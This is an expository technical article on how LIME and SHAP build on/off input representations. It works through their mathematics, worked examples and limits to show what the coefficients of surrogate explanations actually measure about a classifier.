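# On/off input representations in surrogate explanations, and what they can truthfully say about a model

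## From a raw input to an on/off vector and back

A surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain one output of a complicated machine-learning model. The method divides the input into parts, such as the words of a review or the regions of a photograph. It runs the complicated model on many variants of the input with some parts missing, then fits the simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Each part gets a number, positive if its presence tended to raise the output and negative if it tended to lower it. The method needs only the complicated model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier.

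The two dominant methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both remain in wide use. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, reports over 29,000 citations of the SHAP paper, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular despite documented instability when one repeats the same explanation.

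The explanation's numbers are assigned to parts of the input that are present or absent. The method rebuilds an ordinary text, image or table row from each list of present and absent parts and gives that to the model, so the explanation depends a good deal on how this is done.

### Why the explanation has its own representation

Ribeiro and colleagues started from the requirement that people be able to understand an explanation, which mostly rules out using the features inside a modern classifier. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers, and an image classifier works on three colour values for every pixel. A weight on the 212th coordinate of an embedding would not help most readers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore based the explanation on a separate vector of ones and zeros that records which words or image patches are present, while the model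 keeps its own features.

The same separation makes different models comparable. In a companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained how two sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression on single words and a recurrent neural network on sentence embeddings, classified the sentence "This is not bad." Both explanations were bar charts over the same four words.

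$x$ is the raw input to explain, and $f$ is the model, whose output $f(x)$ is a single number such as the probability of one class.

- A **part** is a unit of the input that the method switches on or off as a whole. There are $d$ of them.
- A **presence vector** $z$ is a list of $d$ ones and zeros, 1 for each part that is on and 0 for each part that is off.
- The **forward map** turns a raw input into a presence vector.
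- The **back-map**, written $h_x$, turns a presence vector into a raw input that the model can process. The subscript matters, because the map holds the content of this particular $x$ and is useless for any other.
- The **replacement** is whatever $h_x$ puts where an off part used to be, for example a grey patch.
- The **composed function** is $f(h_x(z))$: first rebuild, then run the model.

The simple model, or **surrogate**, approximates the composed function rather than $f$ itself. With $d$ parts and a deterministic back-map, $h_x$ can produce at most $2^d$ raw inputs, called the **reachable inputs**, while $f$ is defined on far more texts or images.

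### LIME, step by step

LIME first divides the input into parts, which are the distinct words in a text or the superpixels in an image. Superpixels are contiguous patches of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm finds. The vector of all ones represents the input being explained.

Next, LIME draws $n$ random presence vectors. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, trace the default text code, which makes 5,000 draws. For each one, it picks how many words to remove, uniformly between 1 and $d$, then picks which ones at random. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe 1,000 draws, each flipping a fair coin for every superpixel. Despite the word "local" in LIME's name, most of these image samples are far from the original. With 100 superpixels, nearly every draw has between 35 and 65 of them off, and an image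 with just one missing will practically never turn up.

The back-map then rebuilds a raw input from each vector, and LIME runs the model on it and records the output $y_i = f(h_x(z_i))$. LIME explains each class of interest separately.

Each record now gets a weight for its proximity to the original. The default for text and images is

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1}, z_i)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

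where $D$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, and the bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls off. The 2016 paper wrote the distance as one between raw inputs. The default code measures it between presence vectors, and as Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight then depends only on how many parts are off. A review that has lost "the" counts as exactly as close to the original as a review that has lost "not". In the case of 100 superpixels the weights run from about 0.74 with 35 patches off to about 0.26 with 65 off, so they favour the nearer images only mildly.

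Last comes the fit. LIME chooses the coefficients that solve a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(h_x(z_i)) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2 .$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if part $j$ is on in draw $i$ and 0 otherwise. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the surrogate's prediction when every part is off, and $\beta_j$ is the amount the surrogate adds when part $j$ is on, regardless of which other parts are on. The bracket is the surrogate's error on one rebuilt input. Squaring penalises large errors, and $\pi_i$ gives more weight to errors near the original. The last term, with $\lambda = 1$ by default, shrinks coefficients towards zero. With thousands of draws and a few dozen parts it has almost no effect, which is why the mathematical papers on LIME drop it.

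The general formulation in the 2016 paper allows any loss $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)$ for a surrogate $g$, plus any penalty $\Omega(g)$ on its complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues used linear surrogates and capped the number of parts shown at $K$. They chose the $K$ parts with the Lasso (a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero), then refit by least squares. On a laptop, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 draws took under three seconds. An explanation for the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

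### The two maps for text, images and tables

For text, the forward map lists the distinct words of $x$ and marks which of them a given variant still contains. The back-map returns the original text without the off words, keeping the rest in order. If "good" occurs ten times, switching it off deletes all ten and puts nothing in their place. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, count this as an advantage of text, since text classifiers accept inputs of any length and deleting a word actually removes it from the input.

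A vision model cannot process an image with a hole in it, so the back-map keeps the original pixels of each superpixel that is on and paints over each one that is off, by default with the superpixel's own mean colour. The 2016 paper used grey. Pixel $u$ in superpixel $j$ takes the value $z_j x_u + (1 - z_j)\bar{x}_u$, where $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement colour. Whether painting over a superpixel removes the information the model got from it has to be tested by experiment, and the result varies with the colour.

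Tables are awkward to turn into on/off vectors. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default treatment of numerical columns. LIME cuts each column at its quartiles into four bins, and the forward map gives a row a 1 in a column if its value falls in the same bin as the explained row's value, and a 0 otherwise. In Sokol and Flach's example, a feature has value 70 and the bins are below 40, from 40 to 80, and from 80 up. The part is "between 40 and 80", so a row with 55 gets a 1. If the feature is sugar content, a sugar-free product and a bag of sugar both get a 0.

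To turn a presence vector back into a raw input, LIME has to draw a number for each column, because a 0 or a 1 does not determine one. It picks a bin uniformly at random, so each part is on with probability one quarter, and then samples a value inside that bin from a truncated Gaussian (a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges) with the mean and variance of the training data there. It samples each column separately, ignoring any correlation between columns. An "on" part does not keep its original value, so 70 may come back as 43. The same presence vector also gives different rows on different draws, so the composed function is random and the surrogate can at best approximate its average.

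For text and images, a fixed recipe (the same tokenisation or segmentation, and the same replacement) maps each presence vector to exactly one input. The vectors are still sampled at random, but mapping them back to inputs adds no further randomness.

The scheme extends fairly easily to other media. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) explained the multiple-choice answers of six vision-language models, which take video and text together. They used whole frames and single words as the parts, choosing them as the smallest units that mean something to a person. They replaced each off frame with an image of zeros and each off word with whitespace.

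### SHAP's simplified inputs

Lundberg and Lee took over LIME's split between two representations and made it the basis of a general theory. They called the presence vector of the explained input its simplified input, $x'$, and required $h_x(x') = x$: with everything restored, the back-map has to return the original. (Tabular LIME's random back-map breaks this rule.) An explanation in their class is a linear function of a presence vector $z'$,

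$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i ,$$

and it should satisfy $g(z') \approx f(h_x(z'))$ for $z'$ near $x'$. LIME fits this definition exactly, and so do five other methods that they reviewed.

They then asked for three properties. *Local accuracy* requires the surrogate to match $f(x)$ on the explained input. *Consistency* requires that a part's number does not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Missingness* requires that a part already off in the explained input receives zero, so $\phi_i = 0$ whenever $x'_i = 0$.

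Missingness is a weaker condition than its name suggests. In the usual text or image setting, every part of the explained input is on, so the condition applies to none of them. It doesn't constrain what the model does when the method removes a part. That depends on $h_x$, and *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) states that one cannot evaluate the effect of missing features without first defining such a mapping. That paper reverses the notation, with $h_x$ as the forward map and its inverse as the back-map, and the SHAP paper switches to the inverse in one of its theorems.

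Given a back-map, Lundberg and Lee claimed that only one set of numbers has all three properties. These are the Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big],$$

where $S$ runs over the sets of parts without part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the composed function with exactly the parts in $S$ on. In words, switch the parts on one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output moves when part $i$ comes on, and average. Van Batenburg found a gap in the claim. A counterexample in the thesis shows that the three properties are not enough, and that uniqueness needs a fourth, symmetry, by which two parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal numbers. Lundberg and Lee had called it redundant. The formula survives the repair, and the thesis also draws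 out what it depends on: Shapley values are a function of $v$ alone, so nothing $f$ does outside the reachable inputs can affect them.

Most models cannot accept a row with missing entries, so SHAP itself defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the parts in $S$, rather than its output on a single rebuilt input. If the features are independent, one can estimate this expectation by filling the gaps with values from other data. If the model is also linear, filling them with averages is enough, and Lundberg and Lee place LIME's back-map in this last case.

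They also showed that LIME's own regression returns Shapley values if one sets the penalty to zero and swaps the proximity weights for

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

with $|z'|$ the number of parts that are on. The weight is infinite for the full vector and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to be exactly right at both ends.

### A worked example: "not bad film"

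Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "not bad film". The probability of "positive" is 0.8 when both "not" and "bad" are present, 0.1 with only "bad", 0.4 with only "not", and 0.5 with neither. "Film" has no effect on the output. These figures are invented so that readers can check every step by hand.

Three parts give eight presence vectors, and so eight reachable texts, from the full review down to the empty string. We fit the linear surrogate with equal weight on all eight. Each word is on in half of the vectors, independently of the others, so its coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "not" that is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.30. For "bad" it is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0. The coefficient for "film" is also 0, and the intercept is 0.30.

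Shapley values start from the empty text, where the output is 0.5. If "not" is switched on first, the output changes by −0.1, and "bad" then adds 0.4. If "bad" is switched on first, the output changes by −0.4, and "not" then adds 0.7. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad". These are the same coefficients as before, but the intercept is now 0.5.

| Texts | Model | Equal-weight surrogate | Shapley surrogate |
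|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad film", "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "not film", "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "bad film", "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "film", empty text | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.2 on every text. For the full review, it predicts 0.6 and the model gives 0.8. It accounts for 36% of the variance in the model's outputs (0.0225 out of 0.0625). The Shapley surrogate is exact on half of the texts and off by 0.4 on the other half.

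The zero coefficient for "bad" is more striking. Deleting the word from the review lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4, while adding it to "film" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The word has a large effect in both places, but in opposite directions, so the effects average to zero. "Film" also has a coefficient of zero, but for a different reason, and the list of coefficients doesn't distinguish the two cases.

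The coefficients also depend on how the texts are weighted. A fit that gives weight only to the full review and the three texts with one word missing would pass through all four points and give "not" 0.7, "bad" 0.4 and "film" 0. Two defensible settings therefore give "bad" coefficients of 0 and 0.4 for the same model and review. In the companion paper's example, LIME also gave positive coefficients to both "not" and "bad" in "This is not bad.", and Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that only the conjunction of the two words was responsible for the neural network's positive prediction.

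One could also treat "not bad" as a single unit, as Sokol and Flach suggest with their groupings of adjacent words. The surrogate then becomes exact, giving 0.5 without the phrase and 0.8 with it, but the explanation no longer covers "bad film".

### Faithful and meaningful

An explanation is **faithful** if its statements are true of the model's behaviour on a stated set of inputs. Its parts are **meaningful** if the intended readers understand them and reason about them correctly. (The LIME paper uses "meaningful" more loosely, and says that an explanation must be locally faithful to be meaningful.) An explanation can meet one standard without meeting the other. Single words are about as meaningful as parts get, but the additive account of "not bad film" in terms of single words is still off by 0.2 on every text. A surrogate over embedding coordinates might approximate the model closely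 but be of no use to anyone.

Ribeiro and colleagues did test faithfulness. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so the important words were known, and LIME recovered over 90% of them on two sets of product reviews. This is good evidence that LIME finds the words a model uses when the model itself runs on the presence of words. It is weaker evidence for other kinds of model, and it concerns which words appear in the explanation more than what their coefficients mean. They also acknowledged that any fixed set of parts has limits. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching superpixels on and off cannot explain the label, because the tone belongs to all of them. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed estimating the surrogate's fit on the sampled inputs and showing it to the user. In the example above the fit would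 be 36%, and a reader who saw that would probably doubt the zero.

The "stated set of inputs" in the definition is the harder requirement. In their later paper *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) conceded that even when a linear explanation is faithful locally, "it is not easy to know what that local region is". To compare LIME with their new rule-based method, they had to supply a boundary themselves, so they assumed that an explanation covers every row within some distance of the explained row and varied that distance.

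A reader could naturally draw three conclusions from the zero for "bad". The first, that including "bad" leaves the probability unchanged on average over the eight reachable texts, is true. The second, that the word made no difference to this prediction, is false, as the model's own outputs show. The third, that the classifier ignores "bad" in film reviews, goes far beyond anything the eight texts could show. This raises the question of which claims about the model such a fit supports.

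## Mathematical analysis: what the coefficients measure

LIME fits its surrogate to randomly drawn variants of the input, so two runs on the same photograph give slightly different coefficients. Each coefficient is therefore an estimate, and there are formulas for the quantity it estimates when the input is an image, a text or a simple table.

### The limit of an image explanation

Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simplified version of the default image code, with the ridge penalty set to zero and without the optional step that selects a few parts before the final fit. They proved that as the number of draws $n$ grows, the coefficients converge to a fixed vector $\beta$, which depends on the model, the image, the segmentation, the replacement and the bandwidth $\nu$, but not on the random seed.

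The theorem also gives a number of draws that is certain to be enough. To bring the coefficients within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the limit with probability at least $1-\eta$, it suffices to take, up to a numerical constant,

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\max(M, M^2)\, d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta},$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the size of the model's output (1 for a probability). The number of parts $d$ enters as a seventh power, so doubling the number of superpixels multiplies the requirement by at least 128. The bandwidth costs even more. At the default of 0.25 the exponential factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. With 60 superpixels, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the full bound comes to about $3 \times 10^{49}$ draws. LIME makes 1,000.

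Nobody needs that many draws in practice. The bound has to hold for every bounded model, and Garreau and Mardaoui doubt that their method of proof can do much better, but the error for a particular simple model is far smaller. For the two- and three-patch detectors described below, the usual regression formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 per coefficient with 1,000 draws. So the theorem establishes the limit but is nearly useless for judging how close one run is to it.

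Experiments with real networks are less reassuring. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) explained 100 ImageNet photographs with ten random seeds each and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches. With the bandwidth at 0.25, the overlap between lists (shared patches divided by all patches on either list) was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 draws. They attribute this to tiny proximity weights. In their version of the formula, a variant with 10 of 20 patches off has a weight of roughly $10^{-70}$. The squared errors then contribute almost nothing to the objective, so the ridge penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero.

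I would not carry this diagnosis over to the standard code without checking it.

A variant's weight depends on which distance the implementation uses. Tan and colleagues' formula uses the number of patches that are off, whereas the code that Garreau and Mardaoui studied uses cosine distance, which gives a half-off variant a weight of about 0.5. At that weight, the penalty has little effect.

Tan and colleagues proposed building the weights into the sampling. Each patch is on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is their bandwidth, and every draw counts equally. The limit stays the same, and 200 to 400 draws gave stable lists. At $\sigma = 0.25$, that probability is 0.9999999, so 400 draws over 60 patches would almost never switch any patch off. Stable lists at that setting are therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. The method also needed fewer draws than LIME at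 larger bandwidths, where this objection does not apply.

### An average over half-empty images

The limit has an explicit formula. Writing $f$ for the composed function $f(h_x(z))$ and $E$ for the average over random presence vectors,

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c_d}\Big\{\sigma_1 E[\pi f] + \sigma_2 E[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} E[\pi z_k f]\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the proximity weight, and $c_d$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ are constants that depend only on the number of parts and the bandwidth.

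The limit explanation depends on the model only through averages of its output, so it is linear in the model. If a model is the sum of two others, its coefficients are the sums of theirs. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its limit explanation is the average of the trees' limit explanations. Linearity applies to the output that LIME explains, which for a classifier is a probability. A logistic classifier adds up word scores and then converts the total into a probability with a nonlinear function, so the explanations of the separate scores can't be added to get the classifier's explanation.

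When the kernel is very wide, every variant has weight 1 and the constants approach $c_d = 1/4$, $\sigma_1 = -1/2$, $\sigma_2 = 1$ and $\sigma_3 = 0$. Part $j$ is on in half of the draws, so $E[z_j f]$ is half of $E[f \mid z_j = 1]$, the average output when part $j$ is on. The formula reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\big(E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f]\big).$$

The overall average $E[f]$ is halfway between the average output with part $j$ on and the average output with it off. Twice the difference between the "on" average and $E[f]$ is therefore the "on" average minus the "off" average, which is what we calculated in the "not bad film" example.

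The default image settings come close to this case. With 100 superpixels, the default weights raise the average number of patches that are on from 50 to about 51. An image coefficient therefore measures a patch's effect when about half of the other patches are missing, which can differ a lot from the effect of removing that patch from the intact photograph.

### A detector that needs every part

Garreau and Mardaoui applied the formula to a model that outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the replacement is black and the shape touches $p$ patches, switching off any one of them blacks out part of the shape, so the model outputs 1 only when all $p$ patches are on.

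All $p$ patches are on in a fraction $1/2^p$ of the draws, and this is $E[f]$. Among the draws in which one particular patch of the $p$ is on, the fraction is $1/2^{p-1}$. Twice the difference gives each of these patches a coefficient of

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}} - \frac{1}{2^p}\right) = \frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

A patch outside the shape does not change the average, so its coefficient is 0. Results from LIME on handwritten digits, with 1,000 draws and five repetitions, matched this prediction.

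Only the relevant patches therefore get positive coefficients, but the size of those coefficients depends on the segmentation. If a shape lies entirely inside one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1. If a single pixel of the shape falls in a neighbouring patch, both patches get 0.5, even though the model and the photograph have not changed.

One can also work out how well the surrogate fits. The model's output is 1 with probability $2^{-p}$, so its variance is $2^{-p}(1 - 2^{-p})$. The surrogate is a sum of $p$ independent terms. Each on/off variable has variance 1/4, so each term contributes $\beta_j^2/4 = 4^{-p}$. The share of the variance that the surrogate explains is

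$$\frac{p \cdot 4^{-p}}{2^{-p}(1 - 2^{-p})} = \frac{p}{2^p - 1}.$$

For $p = 2$ this is $(2/16)/(3/16) = 2/3$, and for $p = 3$ it is $(3/64)/(7/64) = 3/7$.

| Patches needed | Coefficient of each | Surrogate's prediction for the original (model: 1) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1% |

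With ten patches, the surrogate predicts about 0.01 for an image on which the model outputs 1. The model outputs 0 on almost all of the sampled variants, so a surrogate that is close to zero everywhere has a small squared error.

The coefficients here also depend on the replacement. If a patch's replacement colour is brighter than the threshold, the detector keeps firing when the patch is off, so the patch gets a coefficient of 0 even though the shape runs through it. If a patch has a bright average but contains one dark pixel where the shape needs a bright one, mean-colour replacement makes the detector fire only when that patch is off, so the coefficient is negative.

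### Linear models and the choice of replacement

A linear image model multiplies each pixel value $x_u$ by a weight $\lambda_u$ and adds up the results. If $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement value, the composed function is

$$f(h_x(z)) = \sum_u \lambda_u \bar{x}_u + \sum_{j} z_j \sum_{u \in j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar{x}_u).$$

This is already linear in the presence vector, so the surrogate reproduces it exactly at any bandwidth. The intercept is the model's output on the fully painted-over image, and part $j$ receives

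$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in j} \lambda_u (x_u - \bar{x}_u).$$

Suppose a patch has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.7, and both weights are 1. With black replacement (value 0), the coefficient is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. With the patch's mean colour (0.8), it is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. With white (value 1), it is −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4. The surrogate explains 100% of the variance in all three cases, so its fit doesn't help a reader choose between them. All three coefficients are correct, but each measures how the output changes when the patch replaces a different baseline, which is black, the mean colour or white.

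Mean-colour replacement can miss a patch's influence on the model. The differences $x_u - \bar{x}_u$ add up to zero within each patch, so a patch gets a coefficient of 0 if the model weights all its pixels equally, however bright the patch is and however large the weight. Occlusion experiments on a real image network point to the same weakness.

A neural network has no single set of pixel weights, so Garreau and Mardaoui replaced $\lambda_u$ with an average gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the output changes with a pixel. They averaged it along a straight line from the original image to the fully painted-over one. Summed over a patch, the result equals the score from integrated gradients, another explanation method.

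They compared the top five patches under this approximation with LIME's top five on 1,000 images per model. For small photographs, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve. For larger photographs and three standard networks, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with 0.05 for random lists. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share two or three patches out of five. The coefficient values differed considerably, so the linear formula is only a rough guide to LIME's behavior on smooth networks. It fails for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

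### Text: a different way of drawing variants

Because text LIME draws the number of deleted words uniformly, a variant that keeps one word probably keeps many others. In a long text, any two words are both present in about a third of the variants, compared with a quarter if an independent coin flip decided whether to keep each word.

The limit formula has the same structure as for images, but the correlation changes the constants. For long texts and a wide kernel, Mardaoui and Garreau show that a word's coefficient is approximately proportional to the average output when the word is present, minus the typical average when some other word is present. Working through their constants gives a factor of 3:

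$$\beta_j \approx 3\Big(E[f \mid w_j \text{ present}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k \neq j} E[f \mid w_k \text{ present}]\Big).$$

As a check, take a model that outputs 1 when the word "food" is present and 0 otherwise. The first average is 1. When another word is present, "food" is also present with probability 2/3. The coefficient of "food" is therefore 3(1 − 2/3) = 1, as it should be.

If the model needs $p$ words at once, each gets a coefficient of about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$ under the same conditions, which is 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three. If an image detector needs three patches at once, each patch gets 0.25. The three-word and three-patch coefficients differ only because the inputs are sampled differently, since the model's rule is the same.

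Mardaoui and Garreau used these building blocks to analyse small decision trees. One of their models outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In on/off variables, this is $z_1 + z_2 z_3 - z_1 z_2 z_3$. Because the limit is linear in the model, the coefficients of the three terms can be added up. "Food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the other two words get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. They checked their exact formula against 100 runs of LIME on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, at the default bandwidth, and it matched well. The coefficients of the three words the model uses stood out, and the rest were near zero.

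These coefficients could easily mislead someone who wants to know what would change the prediction. The review contains all three words, and deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1. "Food" has the largest coefficient because it affects the output in many of the shortened reviews, where "about" or "everything" is often missing.

The analysis also covers a linear model on TF-IDF features. TF-IDF gives each word a value that rises with its frequency in the document and falls with the number of documents that contain it. The default version then rescales the whole vector to length one. For a word with model weight $\lambda_j$ and TF-IDF value $\phi_j$, the coefficient is approximately $1.36\,\lambda_j \phi_j$ if the kernel is wide and no single word dominates the vector. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting other words and rescaling increases the values of the words that remain. It is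 the same for every word, so it does not change the ranking or relative sizes of the coefficients. Runs at the default bandwidth agreed closely with this approximation.

Other models are more sensitive to the bandwidth. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. A narrower kernel also makes the limit harder to reach, because the sufficient number of draws grows with $e^{10/\nu^2}$. That number also grows with $d^9$, so doubling the number of distinct words multiplies it by at least 512.

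Neither analysis covers LIME's optional step of selecting a few parts. With independent coin flips and equal weights, leaving a patch out of the regression does not change the limits of the other patches' coefficients. In text, leaving out words does change the limits for the remaining words, because they pick up some of the effect of the omitted words they are correlated with.

### Tables: slab averages and point counts

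Sokol and Flach solved the least-squares problem for a table with two numerical columns, without proximity weights. Each sampled row matches the explained row's bin on both columns, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. Let $w_{11}$, $w_{10}$, $w_{01}$ and $w_{00}$ be the numbers of rows in these four groups, and $N$ their total.

The rows that match on the first column form a slab of the data space, whatever their value in the second column. Let $S_1$ be the model's average output over that slab, $S_2$ the average over the corresponding slab for the second column, and $S$ the average over the whole sample. The intercept and the two coefficients solve

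$$\beta_0 + \frac{w_{11}+w_{10}}{N}\beta_1 + \frac{w_{11}+w_{01}}{N}\beta_2 = S,$$

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 + \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{10}}\beta_2 = S_1, \qquad \beta_0 + \frac{w_{11}}{w_{11}+w_{01}}\beta_1 + \beta_2 = S_2.$$

The surrogate's average prediction must equal the model's average output on the whole sample and on each slab. The coefficients depend on the model only through these averages, but they also depend on the numbers of rows, which vary with how one draws the sample.

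Suppose that a model outputs 1 when a row matches on both columns and 0 otherwise. By symmetry the two coefficients are equal, and three samples give three different values:

| Rows matching on both, first only, second only, neither | Coefficient of each column |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 9 | 0.36 |
| 1, 3, 3, 9 | 0.25 |

The last row has the proportions that LIME's default sampling produces, because each column matches with probability one quarter. The model and the bins are the same in every row.

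Sokol and Flach write that rows matching on neither column can affect only the intercept. This is true of the feature coefficients if one fits the surrogate without an intercept, because these rows then drop out entirely. With an intercept, their own equation includes the overall average $S$, and eight extra rows of this kind lower both coefficients from 0.50 to 0.36 (second row of the table).

Sokol and Flach also describe the reverse case, in which different bins lead to the same explanation. They compare a grid that follows the model's decision boundary with one that ignores it. Adding six rows to one of the grids makes the ratios of row counts agree. If the slab averages also agree, a surrogate without an intercept has the same coefficients on both grids. Someone who controls the sample can therefore steer the explanation. This is easiest when the model outputs only a class label, because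 then only each new row's side of the boundary matters. Sokol and Flach conclude that cutting a column into more than three bins brings little benefit. The on/off vector lumps together all bins except the one containing the explained row, so the edges of that bin matter most.

LIME's proximity weights would not remove this dependence. LIME computes them from the presence vectors, so all rows in a group have the same weight, and halving that weight has the same effect as halving the number of rows in the group.

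### LIME's weights and SHAP's

The weights that turn LIME's regression into SHAP's favour very different variants from LIME's own.

When an input has ten parts, LIME's default weight is about 0.98 for a variant with nine parts on, 0.50 for one with five on and 0.02 for one with a single part on. SHAP's weights for the same variants are 0.1, 0.0014 and 0.1. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original, while SHAP's are equally high near the original and near the empty input, and low in between.

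The influence of a group of variants depends on their number as well as the weight of each. With 100 parts, and excluding the two endpoints that SHAP must fit exactly, about 59% of SHAP's total weight goes to variants with at most ten parts on or at most ten off. Image LIME practically never draws such variants. Text LIME draws every size equally often and then gives more weight to texts that keep more words, so about four fifths of its weight goes to texts that keep at least half of their words.

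The methods can be compared using $D_j(q)$, the average change in the output when part $j$ goes from off to on while each of the other parts is independently on with probability $q$. The input is nearly empty when $q$ is small and nearly intact when $q$ is close to 1. With a wide kernel, LIME's image coefficient is $D_j(1/2)$. Table LIME with quartile bins gives $D_j(1/4)$, ignoring the proximity weights. The Shapley value is the plain average of $D_j(q)$ over all $q$ from 0 to 1. For long texts and a wide kernel, LIME's text coefficient is approximately an average of $D_j(q)$ with weight $6q(1-q)$, so inputs with about half their parts on count most.

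For a detector that needs $p$ parts, $D_j(q) = q^{p-1}$, since switching on part $j$ matters only if the other $p-1$ parts are already on. The coefficients follow directly:

| Parts needed | Image LIME | Text LIME | Table LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.000004 | 0.10 |

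SHAP divides the output equally among the parts that produced it, so its coefficients shrink much more slowly. Image LIME and SHAP give the same coefficients whenever at most two parts interact at a time, because $D_j(q)$ is then a straight line in $q$ and its average equals its value at one half. This is why equal weights and Shapley values gave the same result for "not bad film".

The gap can change how a reader ranks the parts. Take a hypothetical image model that outputs 0.2 if patch A is on, plus 0.8 if patches B, C, D, E and F are all on. On the original image it outputs 1. Image LIME gives A a coefficient of 0.2 and each of the others 0.05, so A looks four times as important as B. SHAP gives A 0.2 and the others 0.16 each. Yet removing A from the original lowers the output only to 0.8, while removing B lowers it to 0.2. Both methods put A first because they average over backgrounds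 where some of the patches C to F are missing and B therefore has no effect. To find which single patch matters most to this prediction, one can switch off one patch at a time, which here takes six extra runs of the model.

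## Mathematical analysis: what the on/off variants leave undetermined

We can answer a precise question by switching off one patch at a time, but this method, like LIME and SHAP, runs the model only on inputs that the back-map can build. For a photograph with 60 superpixels, there are about $10^{18}$ such inputs, and every one is the same photograph with some patches painted over. None of the three methods uses the model's output on any other input, including different photographs and slightly altered versions of this one.

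### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two models, $f$ and $g$, give the same output on every reachable input of $x$. LIME's presence vectors and weights do not depend on the model, so with the same random seed, the regressions for $f$ and $g$ have the same rows, weights and outputs, and therefore the same coefficients. The Shapley values are also the same, since they depend only on the composed function. Using a decision tree as the surrogate or drawing all $2^d$ vectors would not distinguish $f$ from $g$, because any fitting method returns the same result on identical data.

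For tabular data, SHAP usually replaces the switched-off features with values from other rows. This widens the set of inputs, since 100 background rows give up to $100 \times 2^d$ hybrid rows. The same argument applies, because two models that agree on all of those rows get the same explanation.

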